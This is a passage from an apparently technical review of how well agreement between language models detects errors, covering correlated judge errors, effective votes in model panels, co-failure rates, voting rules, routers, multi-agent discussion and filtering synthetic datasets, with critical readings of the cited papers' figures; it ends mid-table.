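*Consistency Is the Key* (Gupta, Panicker and colleagues, 2025) tests ConFactCheck, a system that turns the details in a text into questions. Suppose a response says that Argentina won the football World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2006. The system picks out the years, generates the question "When did Argentina win the World Cup?" and gets the answer 1978, 1986 and 2022. GPT-4.1-mini compares the two sets of years and reports a mismatch. When the details match, the system also checks the model's confidence by measuring how much probability the model gave to the alternatives.

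Either the model that wrote the response or another model can answer the new questions. The researchers tried both with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on two sets of trivia questions. The scores below summarize precision and recall, and a perfect detector would score 1.

| Who wrote the response | Questions | Same model checks | Other model checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Natural Questions | 0.73 | 0.71 |
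| Llama | WebQuestions | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Qwen | Natural Questions | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Qwen | WebQuestions | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The second model did slightly worse in three of four comparisons. The differences are small enough to be noise, but they show no sign of a benefit from changing models.

One likely reason is that asking a new question can already lead the first model to contradict itself. A model may add a wrong date to a flowing paragraph and still give the right one when asked for it alone. The second model also makes its own mistakes, each of which can cause a correct detail to be flagged. Both models were small and about equally capable, so a stronger checker might have helped more. The result still shows that developers should compare using a second model with the cheaper option of asking the first one again in a different way.

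### False claims that two models both accept

None of the tests of these systems counts the false claims that pass because both models accept them. Gorbett and colleagues measured this directly, mainly as the share of false claims that both models in a pair accepted. They tested 15 open models from five families, ranging from 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, on claims from five datasets. The claims included plain statements of fact, answers to questions about popular misconceptions, and statements about the content of a passage or the tone of a film review.

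The researchers measured each model's opinion in two ways. They asked the model whether a claim was true and recorded the probability it gave to "Yes". They also used a probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to tell true claims from false ones based on the model's internal activity. Two models might give the same wrong answer but represent the claim differently internally, in which case their probes would share fewer errors than their answers do.

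Taken at face value, the models' written answers led both members of a pair to accept 30.2% of false claims, largely because models answer yes too readily. The researchers corrected for this by raising the threshold for a yes until each model accepted as many claims as its probe did. False agreement then fell to 13.3%, compared with 9.1% for the probes, which did better because they were more accurate. In the formula, the part due to chance was 9.3 percentage points for the corrected answers and 5.4 for the probes, while the part due to correlation was nearly the same, at 4.0 and 3.7.

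Choosing models from different families had much less effect than one might expect. The researchers tested this with two kinds of probe, one based on the difference between a model's average activity on true claims and on false ones, and one fitted by logistic regression.

| | Error correlation, same family | Error correlation, different families | False agreement, same family | False agreement, different families |
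|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 0.36 | 0.26 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic regression | 0.42 | 0.35 | 8.4% | 8.9% |

The formula helps explain why. If two models each accept 20% of false claims, cutting the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.2%, because the part due to chance stays at 4%. A small difference in accuracy can easily cancel that gain. Two of the five families had only one model each, and these models were less accurate than average, but leaving them out didn't change the conclusion. Gorbett and colleagues made this comparison with probes, so the figures might differ for written answers.

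Individual pairs varied far more than families did, with false agreement ranging from 0.5% to 29%. Picking the pair with the least correlated errors could even make results worse. On the plain statements of fact, both models in that pair accepted 4.9% of false claims, compared with 0.6% for the best pair. On the yes-or-no questions about passages, the figures were 12.8% and 6.3%. The least correlated models were also weaker, like the checker in the last row of the first table in this section. On average, disagreement between two probes exposed only about 40% of the better probe's errors.

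For someone who keeps the claims that two models both accept, the share of those claims that are false matters more. With the bar for a yes adjusted as before, this share for a typical pair's written answers ranged from 8% to 37% across three of the datasets, and was below 3% on the plain statements of fact. Half the claims in the test were false, so the share would be lower in a collection where most claims are true.

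### A lower bound without an answer key

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to prove that two models share errors without knowing which claims are true. They give each model two opposite claims, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. Exactly one must be true, so a model that accepts both has made a mistake. If two models each accept both claims, they have accepted the same false one.

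In their example, two models judge 100 such pairs of claims, and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those, both also accept the true claim. The developer can see these 6 cases without an answer key, and so knows that both models accept the false claim in at least 6% of pairs, though the real figure is 10%.

Flagging disagreement misses the other 4 cases because at least one model gives wrong answers that are consistent with each other. If both models say that 61 is larger than 72 and not smaller, they contradict neither themselves nor each other. If the labels "true" and "false" were swapped on that pair of claims, the same responses would be a shared correct answer. This is the identification problem from the section on copying. The only guaranteed upper limit on shared errors is the rate at which both models accept the same claim. For written answers, that rate was typically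 71% to 94% of the pairs, which is too high to be useful.

Dawid and Skene's model, which assumes that errors are independent, gave a lower but unreliable estimate of the upper limit on false agreement. For written answers about film reviews, actual false agreement exceeded the estimated limit in 51 of 78 model pairs.

The lower bound captures more false agreement when the models contradict themselves more often. It accounted for 71% to 98% of false agreement in the models' original written answers, partly because the models said yes to almost anything. After the researchers adjusted for this, it accounted for 30% to 78%. On the three datasets where 8% to 37% of jointly accepted claims were false, it could certify only 2% to 11% as false. For one type of probe judging claims about passages, it accounted for just 5% of false agreement, because in 73% of the cases both probes had accepted the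 false claim in a pair and rejected the true one. Training a model to give consistent answers would bring the bound close to zero but would not necessarily reduce its mistakes.

The bound also requires pairs of statements that are true opposites. The researchers could build theirs from the structure of the datasets, but a developer with ordinary text would have to write them or have a model do it. "The bridge opened in 1932" and "The bridge opened in 1937" are not true opposites, because both can be false. If they are, two models that reject both statements are right, and two that accept both have each made two mistakes.

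### Finding errors among the claims models agree on

The lower bound shows that shared errors exist but doesn't identify the ones it misses. Gorbett and colleagues therefore tried ranking the claims that both probes had accepted, so that a person with limited time could review the most doubtful first. The simplest ranking orders claims by the confidence of the less certain probe. Of the 10% of claims it ranked most doubtful, 23% were false, compared with 10% of a random selection.

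They also trained a detector on examples of shared errors. With one type of probe, the detector scored a shared error higher than a true claim 82% of the time on data like its training data, but only about 64% of the time on a new dataset. In some cases it did worse than guessing.

Reading both models' internal activity worked no better than reading one. A probe trained to tell true claims from false ones found shared errors better than the special detector, with a score of 90%. Once two models agree, a more accurate reading of one may therefore be more useful than any further comparison between them. But that reading depends on labelled examples from the same kind of data, which a developer who relies on agreement usually doesn't have.

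## Why a panel of models is worth fewer votes than it has members

A disagreement flag can work with one good checker, but a vote relies on its members' mistakes cancelling out. When the members share mistakes, a large panel behaves like a smaller one. The number of *effective votes* is the number of independent voters that would carry as much information as the correlated panel. For k voters with an average error correlation of ρ, it is

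k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The statistician Leslie Kish published this formula in the 1960s for surveys, where people from the same neighbourhood tend to give similar answers. Averaging k independent errors divides their variance by k, but averaging correlated errors divides it only by the number of effective votes. The panel is worth k votes if ρ is 0 and one vote if ρ is 1.

### Nine judges worth about two votes

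Kohli applied the formula to nine models from seven families. Each model said whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the most common answer among 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes.

Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help. As k grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ, or about 2.6 votes here. A panel of five of the judges was worth 1.96 votes on average, and adding the other four raised that by only 0.22.

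The limit applies only if new judges are as correlated with the panel as the existing ones are with each other. A tenth judge with unrelated errors would raise the total to 2.62 votes if all votes counted equally, and to 3.18 if its vote had the ideal weight. But such a judge is hard to find. Pairs from the same family had a correlation only 0.047 higher than pairs from different families, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different families. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the remaining seven were worth 1.93 votes, fewer than the original nine were worth. Rewording the instructions made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456.

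All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs. They were right on 290 of them, the 90.9% reported in the first section, and wrong on the other 29. Unanimity was still a useful sign that an answer was right, since the majority was right only 63.1% of the time when the panel split.

Kohli deliberately included sentence pairs on which people disagreed, so a judge could be "wrong" just by reading an ambiguous sentence differently from most people. But the panel was worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people gave the same answer. In one further test, judges chose the more plausible of two explanations, and in another, the better of two chatbot replies.

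| Test | Error correlation | Effective votes | Panel right | Best judge right | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Explanations | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Chatbot replies | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The best single judge beat the panel on three tests and practically tied with it on the other. This comparison slightly favours the single judge, because Kohli identified the best one from the results. The best judge was Qwen3-32B on the first set of sentence pairs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the second, so a developer without labelled examples could easily have chosen the wrong one.

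Human raters' errors were correlated too. Kohli estimated that ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the three tests with human labels, which implies error correlations of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. These figures probably overstate how independent people's errors are, because the answer key came from the same group. If most of them misread a sentence in the same way, their misreading was counted as correct.

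### Whether better counting can recover the lost votes

Kohli also tried to close the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy expected from independent judges. Dawid and Skene's model, which estimates each judge's error rates from the verdicts alone, scored 70.7% on the first set of sentence pairs, worse than a simple majority. It did best on the explanations, where it raised accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5% and closed 11% of the gap. Weighting judges by their measured accuracy never gained more than 0.2 points, even though the weights came from the answer key. Another method, which gives less weight to judges with correlated errors, closed 21% of the gap on chatbot replies but did worse than the majority on explanations.

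Kohli's conclusion that no weighting scheme can extract a third independent vote from the panel is stronger than the results support. Choosing the best judge amounts to giving that judge all the weight, and on the second set of sentence pairs it would have closed 46% of the gap. The 11% figure describes the methods Kohli tested and isn't a limit on others. For example, one version of CARE, described in the section on copying, consistently beat majority voting, though with different panels.

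### Questions that every model gets wrong

The effective-votes formula uses only correlations between pairs of models, so it can't show how often a whole panel fails together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measures this with the co-failure rate, β, which is the share of questions on which every model in a pool is wrong.

A system that must return one of its members' answers is wrong whenever all of them are wrong. If that happens on a fraction β of questions, the system's accuracy can't exceed 1 − β. This limit applies to every kind of vote and to routers, which pick one model to answer each question. Any such system can beat its best member by at most that member's error rate minus β.

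Few panel votes come close to the limit. In Kohli's main test, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, so β was 5.1% and the limit was 94.9%. The panel scored 72.0% because the majority often chose a wrong answer even when at least one judge had the right one.

Chen proves that pairwise correlation cannot determine β, using an example with three models. The table presents that example as four questions and shows which models get each one wrong.

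| Question | Wrong among models A, B and C | Wrong among models D, E and F |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | D |
| 2 | A and B | E |
| 3 | A and C | F |
| 4 | B and C | D, E and F |

Every model is wrong on two questions out of four. Any two models in the same group are both wrong on one, as expected by chance, so ρ is 0 and each group has three effective votes. But A, B and C are never all wrong on the same question, while D, E and F are all wrong on one question out of four.

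In the example, a majority vote among A, B and C gets only one question right, while a majority vote among D, E and F gets three, so the group with the lower β has the less accurate vote. Neither effective votes nor β can replace measuring a panel's accuracy on questions with known answers.

In June 2026, Chen measured β in a pool of up to 67 models from 21 developers. The pool ranged from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 down to models small enough to run on a laptop.

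| Test | Models | Questions | All models wrong | β | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 67 | 330 | 17 | 5.2% | 3.0% to 8.1% |
| Harder competition mathematics | 67 | 298 | 13 | 4.4% | 2.3% to 7.3% |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 63 | 5 | 7.9% | 2.6% to 17.6% |
| Science, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 3% |
| Science, free response | 18 | 79 | 10 | 12.7% | 6.2% to 22.0% |

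On the first mathematics test, the best model was right 83.6% of the time, and a perfect router would have reached 94.8%. Chen also used the pairwise correlations to predict β, assuming that a single common factor, such as difficulty, made the models fail together. The prediction was 2.1%, but the real rate was 5.2%, about 2.5 times as high. The two rates must match for two models, and the gap widened as Chen added more. This suggests that there are some questions that nearly every model gets wrong, however many models there are.

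The evidence comes from very few questions. If 5 of the 17 mathematics failures were marking errors, β would fall from 5.2% to 3.6%. This is plausible, since marking errors caused some of the unanimous failures in Liu's science test. Chen re-marked all the answers after finding that an earlier program penalized wordy models, in one case by 26 percentage points. The pool also left out model versions built for long reasoning, which might have solved some of the 17 problems. Marking errors are less likely in the programming result, because Chen used only problems for which the marking program accepted a known correct solution.

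The two science tests used the same source of questions, but Chen removed the answer options for the free-response version. Of the 79 free-response questions that all 18 models answered, there were 10 that no model got right. The multiple-choice versions had no such questions. Chen concludes that the format determines how often models fail together.

Lucky guesses could explain much of the difference. If 18 models guessed at random among four options, they would all be wrong on only 0.6% of questions, so β would be almost zero even if none of them knew anything. A router can't distinguish a lucky guess from knowledge, which makes the 1 − β limit nearly meaningless for a large pool answering multiple-choice questions. Removing the options also made the questions harder. Among the 11 models tested on both versions, average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%, which would raise β even if the models'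 errors became no more alike.

Five language models marked the free responses, and the number of questions that every tested model failed depends on how many markers had to accept a response. Chen required a majority, which gave 10 questions. Requiring only one marker would have given 3, and requiring all five would have given 19. Even the lowest count is above zero, and Chen had to leave out 51 questions, mostly harder ones, because some responses were missing. So shared failure is probably more common on open questions than multiple-choice tests suggest, but 12.7% is a rough estimate.

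### Five ways to count up to 125 votes

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested whether many more votes could make up for shared errors. They gave questions with two possible answers to five open models, which ranged from 4 to 235 billion parameters. Each model answered each question 25 times, for up to 125 votes per question.

The researchers compared five rules for choosing an answer. Four were to take a majority vote, take the answer with the highest reported confidence, weight each vote by its reported confidence, or give more weight to answers that the models expected to be popular. The fifth, the "surprisingly popular" rule, selects the answer that gets more votes than the models predicted. No rule consistently beat a single answer across the four sets of questions, and some helped on one set but hurt on another.

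The title *Consensus is Not Verification* is fair, but the paper's tests are weaker evidence about voting in general than it suggests. One set used the 35 hard questions from Humanity's Last Exam described earlier. The models usually got these wrong, so a majority vote would tend to lower accuracy. Another set used questions about events after the models' training data ended. Accuracy was close to 50%, so the models probably had no useful information for any rule to extract.

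The results for a third set, on common sense, are hard to believe. Single answers from one of the models were right 65.0% of the time, but a majority of its 25 answers was right only 41.2% of the time. Both figures can be true only if the model was almost always unanimous when its majority was right and split about 60 to 40 when its majority was wrong. With splits that close, the majority should have changed often between runs. Yet when the researchers changed the randomness setting, the majority changed in only 1.5% of cases. A difference in how they scored single answers and majorities seems a more likely explanation for the gap than a real effect of voting.

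The remaining 100 questions were ordinary yes-or-no questions about facts, from a set called BoolQ. On these, the majority of 25 answers from one model scored between 0.1 points worse and 5.9 points better than a single answer. With so few questions, the margin of error was seven to ten points either way, so the test could easily have missed a small but useful gain.

Two-option questions are in one important respect the least favourable setting for voting, because wrong votes can't split between different answers, though the researchers describe them as the most favourable. In a separate mathematics test, the researchers found that when several models failed the same problem, they all gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time, so the wrong votes split on nearly half of these problems. Such splits help explain why Liu's four-model panel gained much more on competition mathematics than on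 multiple-choice science questions.

### Answers that are more popular than expected

The surprisingly popular rule, which Prelec, Seung and McCoy published in 2017, is meant to find the truth when most people are wrong. Each voter answers a question and predicts how everyone else will answer. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues explain it with the question "Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania?" The capital is Harrisburg, but many people assume it is Philadelphia, which is much larger.

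Suppose 80% of people say "yes" and expect 95% of others to agree. The remaining 20% know the answer is "no" but also know the mistake is common, so they expect 80% to say "yes". The average prediction is 92% for "yes" (0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80%), which leaves 8% for "no". Since "no" actually gets 20% of the vote, it is more popular than predicted, and the rule correctly selects it.

The rule needs an informed minority who know the truth and also know that most others don't. If every model answered that Philadelphia was the capital and predicted that 95% of the others would agree, "yes" would win because its 100% of the vote would exceed the predicted 95%. The rule can also overturn a correct majority if a few models mistake a myth for a little-known fact, because they will then predict that most others disagree with them, just as informed voters would.

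Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found no stable minority of this kind. On the questions from Humanity's Last Exam, selecting the *less* surprising answer was right 80% of the time, so the rule usually picked the wrong one. The paper reports in an appendix that the rule brought large gains on these questions, but the accuracies listed there for single models, from 8% to 29%, show none. On the other sets, reversing the rule gave results close to chance. The models predicted each other's votes quite well, but this did not help them identify the correct answer.

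*Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) tests a version of the rule that estimates the models' predictions from how often each pair of models gives particular answers together, instead of asking for them. It then selects the answer whose votes most exceed the estimate. This was no better than majority voting either. Patterns of past agreement can show which votes to expect, but they don't show when a minority has information the others lack.

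### When a vote beats its members

Whether voting helps depends partly on what the vote is compared with. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions that law students and legal experts had written and reviewed. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of them. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%, and the researchers conclude that voting does not help. However, the vote beat 11 of the 15 models, and the average model was right on only 74.6%. Someone who didn't know which model was best at Colombian law would probably have done better with the vote than with a model chosen at random.

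Shared errors still made the vote much less accurate than it could have been. If their errors had been independent, 15 models of these abilities would have produced a correct majority about 99% of the time. On average, 87% of the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option. That figure may be somewhat inflated, because a question that only one model fails could count as complete agreement.

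At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time. The figure is therefore weak support for the researchers' view that the group "knows" nearly all the answers but can't identify them by voting. The five questions that every model failed are also a poor guide to shared ignorance, because one depended on a legal document the researchers hadn't given the models.

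A panel's majority vote can be less accurate than its best member even when the models' errors are independent. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and two others 70%. Their majority is right 86.8% of the time, because the weaker models sometimes outvote the stronger one when it is right. Chen tested all 455 possible groups of three from a pool of 15 models. On average, the majority was 10 points less accurate than the best member on a hard test and 2 points less accurate on an easier one.

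Voting did better in Chen's tests when the models were about equally good. Chen compared votes among six models, each 74% to 86.5% accurate, with votes among repeated answers from the best model. Errors had a correlation of 0.42 between different models and 0.80 between repeated answers, so three votes were worth 1.63 effective votes when they came from different models and 1.15 when they came from the same one. With three votes each, the mixed panel was 2.7 points more accurate on average, and it led by 1 to 5 points in all 60 of Chen's splits of the data. On competition mathematics, where the different models' errors had a correlation of 0.59, its lead was 2 points and could have been due to chance.

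### Training a program to weigh the answers

A developer with labelled questions can train a program, called a router, to choose which model's answer to use. Chen trained routers that read only the question, and they did barely better than always using the model that was best overall. When GPT-5-mini acted as the router, with a summary of each model's strengths, it sent every question to that same model. It is apparently hard to predict from a question's wording which model will get it right.

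Kallem (2026), in *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, also gave the program the answers from three small models. For each answer, its inputs were how closely the answer resembled the others, how confident the model was, how accurate that model had been on similar questions, and how another model rated the reasoning. Kallem trained the program on about 3,200 questions with known answers and tested it on 800 others, covering arithmetic, science, common sense and popular misconceptions.

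| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One of the three models at random | 45.0% |
| Majority vote | 52.2% |
| Best single model for each test | 55.6% |
| Trained program | 60.3% |

The trained program beat the best model by about 4.6 points because it learned when to trust agreement and when to trust a minority. A simpler version of the program fell from 59.1% accuracy to 54.0%, below the best single model, when Kallem removed its measures of similarity between answers.

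Two details cast doubt on these exact figures, however. Kallem reports using 1,000 questions from TruthfulQA, which contains only 817. In one of the examples, most of the models repeat a myth about vaccines while two others answer cautiously, which can't happen with three models. The general approach is still plausible, because labelled questions supply the information that voting lacks. But a program trained on one set of models and subjects may perform badly on another, and a developer without reliable labels can't train it at all.

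### Models that see each other's answers

In all the panels so far, the models voted without seeing each other's answers. Many systems instead let models discuss a question first so they can correct each other. Discussion can produce an answer that no model gave at the start, so a β measured on the first answers doesn't strictly limit a panel that discusses. But discussion also makes the votes less independent. If it raised the error correlation of a nine-member panel from 0.391 to 0.8, the panel's effective votes would fall from 2.18 to 1.22.

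In *One Axis, No Brake*, Hu tested how models respond to each other's votes. A model answered a multiple-choice question, saw how many other models had chosen a different answer, and then answered again. When Qwen2.5-7B was asked why an ice cube melts in someone's hand, it first answered correctly that heat moves from the hand to the ice. After seeing three others choose the opposite, it changed its answer to match theirs.

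An ideal system would block changes like this one and allow those that correct mistakes. To tell them apart, it would have to determine whether the first answer was right, which is the original problem. Hu tested several signals of a model's correctness, including its stated confidence, the probabilities of its words and its internal activity. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best signal for each model and test scored between 0.64 and 0.89. Blocking about 95% of the harmful changes also blocked most of the helpful ones.

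In groups that answered repeatedly, the outcome depended mostly on how many members were right at the start.

| Questions | Final answer right when most started right | Final answer right when most started wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Popular misconceptions | 71% to 100% | 0% to 32% |
| School science | 94% to 100% | 0% to 36% |

Discussion in these groups therefore tended to produce the answer an initial vote would have given, but with more agreement. A user who saw a five-to-four split before the discussion would know the answer was doubtful, but the same panel may be unanimous afterwards. Increasing the groups from 6 to 24 members made no difference. On the misconception questions, groups of different models scored 60% to 66%, while their best members scored 71% to 77%.

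Hu's groups were small, most had members from only one family, and the models were weak by the standards of 2026. When testing individual models, Hu showed them only how others had voted. A good argument might persuade a model to correct a mistake where a vote count wouldn't, so the results may not apply to discussions in which models explain their reasoning. How a system presents other models' answers also matters. Models abandoned correct answers about 2.2 times as often when the others were unanimously wrong as when they disagreed among themselves.

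False claims can also spread when models exchange full responses. In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Jamshidi (2026) had six models discuss 1,317 trivia and misconception questions over five rounds. Jamshidi describes the spread of false claims with a reproduction number, as epidemiologists do for a disease. A value above 1 means the spread sustains itself. The number was 1.08 in ordinary discussion and 1.21 in networks where a few models had many connections. A defence that gave less weight to unreliable models, isolated the worst ones and checked claims against outside information reduced the overall figure to 0.81 and raised accuracy from 81.2% to 86.7%. Because the defence used outside information, the improvement doesn't show that discussion alone can stop false claims from spreading.

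## Filtering and correcting synthetic data by model agreement

In a synthetic dataset, one model (the generator) usually writes the items and their labels, and one or more other models (the checkers) answer or judge them. When the models disagree, the developer can keep the generator's label, delete the item, replace the label with the one most models support, or send the item to a person.

None of these choices corrects a mistake that the models share, because all of them apply only to disputed items. Deleting those items makes the dataset smaller and changes its mix, since models disagree more about some kinds of item than others. Relabelling keeps every item but overwrites some correct labels. Human review also keeps every item and is usually the most accurate, but it costs money. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) uses only relabelling, with the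 majority vote of eleven models as an approximation of the true label for every text.

### An example with popular misconceptions

Suppose a generator labels 10,000 claims as true or false, of which 9,000 are ordinary and 1,000 concern popular misconceptions. The generator and a checker each misjudge 5% of the ordinary claims and 70% of the misconception claims, and their errors are independent within each group. The generator therefore mislabels 450 ordinary claims and 700 misconception claims, or 11.5% of the total.

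The two models agree on 8,725 claims. If the developer keeps only those, the overall error rate falls by about half, to 5.9%. But the error rate among the remaining misconception claims rises from 70% to 84.5%, because both models are right on 90 of them and wrong on 490. These claims now account for about 96% of the errors left in the dataset.

The next table compares the four choices. For relabelling, a third model with the same error rates breaks each tie, and the human reviewer is always right.

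| Disputed claims | Claims left | Wrong overall | Misconception claims left | Wrong among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept as they are | 10,000 | 11.5% | 1,000 | 70% |
| Deleted | 8,725 | 5.9% | 580 | 84.5% |
| Relabelled by a third model | 10,000 | 8.5% | 1,000 | 78.4% |
| Corrected by a person | 10,000 | 5.1% | 1,000 | 49% |

Deletion reduces the number of wrong misconception labels from 700 to 490, but relabelling increases it to 784, because the third model usually repeats the misconception and overrules whichever model was right. The person has to review 1,275 claims, half of which already had the right label.

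Deletion also removes correct answers unevenly. It discards 5% of the generator's correct labels on ordinary claims but 70% of those on misconception claims. Adding checkers makes this worse. If the developer keeps only claims on which four such models agree, the overall error rate falls to 3.2%, but 97% of the remaining misconception labels are wrong. Only 8 of the generator's 300 correct misconception labels are kept.

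Over the whole dataset, the two models' errors correlate at about 0.37, close to Kohli's 0.39 for nine judges. A small group of misleading items can therefore produce a realistic correlation by itself.

A small test in *Generate-Then-Validate* (2025) shows a similar overlap in real data. The models Phi-2 and Gemini answered 64 computer-generated multiple-choice questions. Phi-2 got six wrong and Gemini got seven. They chose the same wrong answer on four questions, but fewer than one such match would be expected if their errors were unrelated. Keeping only the questions on which the models agreed would have lowered Phi-2's error rate from 9.4% to about 7%. If the errors had been unrelated, the rate would have fallen to 1% or less.

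### When agreement makes labels worse

The misconception claims get worse for the same reason that adding voters harms a majority when each voter is usually wrong. If two models each err at rate p, independently, on a group of two-option items, the error rate among the items they agree on is

p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

Filtering squares the odds that a label is wrong. For the ordinary claims, odds of 1 to 19 become 1 to 361, or an error rate of 0.3%. For the misconception claims, odds of 7 to 3 become 49 to 9, or an error rate of 84.5%. Squaring makes odds below one smaller and odds above one larger, so when the models have equal error rates, filtering lowers the share of wrong labels if they err less than half the time and raises it if they err more.

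If the two models have different error rates, the filter multiplies the generator's odds of being wrong by the checker's, so whether filtering helps depends only on the checker. A checker that gets 40% of the misconception claims wrong would lower the error rate among them from 70% to 61%, however often the generator is wrong on other claims. A more accurate checker is therefore most valuable if it is right about the claims that weaker models usually get wrong, which a gain in average accuracy may not show.

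With more than two possible answers, the filter helps as long as the checker is right more often than it repeats the generator's mistake. If two models that are both wrong give the same answer 60% of the time, the HELM average, the break-even error rate rises from 50% to 62.5%. Having more possible answers helps least with misconceptions, because they have one tempting wrong answer.

Majority voting can raise average accuracy while making a correct answer less likely on most problems. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), small Qwen and Llama models answered 198 hard science problems repeatedly. Using each model's most common answer instead of a single answer raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. But it lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the problems for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. The averages still rose because the gains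 on a minority of problems were larger. These votes were within one model, but a developer who measured only average accuracy would also miss such losses with a panel of models.

### A panel that checks product records

In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) describe a pipeline at Amazon that combines a panel of models with human review. They generated 12,726 product records in Spanish, French, Italian and German. Each record has a product description, an attribute such as colour, a value for that attribute, and a label. The label is "correct" if the description supports the value, "incorrect" if it contradicts the value, and "unknown" if it does neither. For a laptop stand described as having a "Silver Finish", the colour silver is correct, black is incorrect, and a weight of 1.2 kg is unknown.

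Seven models from different developers each judged every record with three versions of the instructions, making 21 judges. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so the panel was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation was 0.53 between judges that used the same model and 0.34 between judges that used different models. The 267,246 judgments cost $290.50 in total.

The panel's majority matched the original label on 11,310 records, and the researchers accepted those without review. An expert judged the other 1,416 (11.1%) and found the original label wrong on 946 of them (66.8%).

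To estimate how many errors remained among the accepted records, an annotator audited 400. In 100 of these the judges had been unanimous, and the annotator overturned none. In the other 300 the judges had been split, and the annotator overturned 12, or 4%. Unanimous records made up 40.8% of all the accepted ones, so the researchers estimated the error rate among accepted records as

0.408 × 0% + 0.592 × 4% = 2.37%

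Before the expert's review, the error rate across the whole dataset was therefore

0.889 × 2.37% + 0.111 × 66.8% = 9.5%

which gives a label accuracy of 90.5%. Assuming that the expert made no mistakes, the review reduced the second part to zero. That left 0.889 × 2.37%, or 2.1%, and raised the accuracy to 97.9%.

On these figures, the panel's disagreement exposed 946 of about 1,214 wrong labels, or 78%. The researchers' counts also allow an estimate of what the other choices would have achieved.

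| The 1,416 disputed records | Records left | Estimated label accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the original label | 12,726 | 90.5% |
| Use the panel's vote | 12,726 | 92.9% |
| Delete | 11,310 | 97.6% |
| Let the expert decide | 12,726 | 97.9% |

The panel was much better at finding doubtful labels than at replacing them. Its vote was wrong on 630 of the disputed records, including 470 where the original label was right. The paper also reports that 98% of the labels the panel flags as wrong are wrong. That figure must use a different definition, because the expert upheld a third of the labels the panel disputed.

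Deleting the disputed records would have been almost as accurate as expert review, but it would have distorted the mix of labels. The published accuracy figures imply that the panel disputed at least 24% of the records labelled "incorrect" and at most about 4% of those labelled "correct". Deletion would therefore have removed many of the contradictions from a dataset meant to test whether models notice them. Expert review changed the mix much less, lowering the share of "incorrect" labels from 17.6% to 15.8%.

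### How far to trust the 97.9%

No person looked at 10,910 of the records (86%), so the estimate depends heavily on the audit. The audit found no errors in 100 unanimous records, but if 3% of unanimous labels were wrong, a random sample of 100 would still contain no errors about one time in twenty. At that error rate, the whole dataset would be 96.8% accurate. Scarinci and colleagues give a 95% interval of 96.7% to 99.0%, but it accounts for sampling error only in the split votes. If the error rates for split and unanimous votes were both at the top of their plausible ranges, the accuracy would be about 95.7%.

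The people who checked the labels also worked on the project, and a single expert decided all 1,416 disputed records. A second annotator labelled the 400 audited records without seeing the first one's answers, and the two agreed on 395. The paper also reports that the second annotator would have overturned only five of the panel's labels. That can't be right if the first overturned twelve, because the two would then differ on at least seven records, and they differed on only five. Their strong agreement is still reassuring, but the lower overturn rate should not count as evidence that the panel was better than the first audit suggested.

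Even the pessimistic estimate is a large improvement on 90.5%. Two features of the task help explain this. The judges had the product description in front of them, so they had to read carefully but didn't have to recall facts about the world. They also had no particular reason to repeat the errors in the original labels, which came from a different process. The pipeline chose a label first and then generated a record to fit it, so a label was wrong when the record didn't fit.

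The judges shared a tendency to read too much into the text. In one record, the panel accepted the claim that a wall clock had no alarm when the description simply didn't mention one. In another, it accepted "flexible fit" as a type of frame because the safety glasses were described as comfortable. The expert caught these errors because the original labels differed from the panel's. If the generator had shared the judges' tendency, its labels would have matched theirs and the expert would have missed the errors.

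Other filters that show the checking models the evidence have also done well in small audits. For *Task Matters* (2025), GPT-4o and a version of DeepSeek-R1 checked questions, answers and their supporting passages. People then reviewed 90 of the items that passed and found no errors, which is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%.

### Labels that come from instructions

In *PADMÉ*, Chang, Mao and Qi (2026) built a dataset for testing models that grade customer-service agents. An agent handled the same customer request twice, with different instructions about how well to perform on one criterion, such as friendliness. They labeled the run with instructions to perform better as the better run. This label is wrong if the agent ignored its instructions or the conversation went badly for another reason. Two small models compared the runs without seeing the instructions, and the pipeline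 deleted a pair if either model preferred the run labeled worse.

Six people rated 150 pairs, with three people on each pair, and the researchers compared the labels with the majority's preference.

| | Pairs | Labels that people agreed with |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 150 | 110 (73.3%) |
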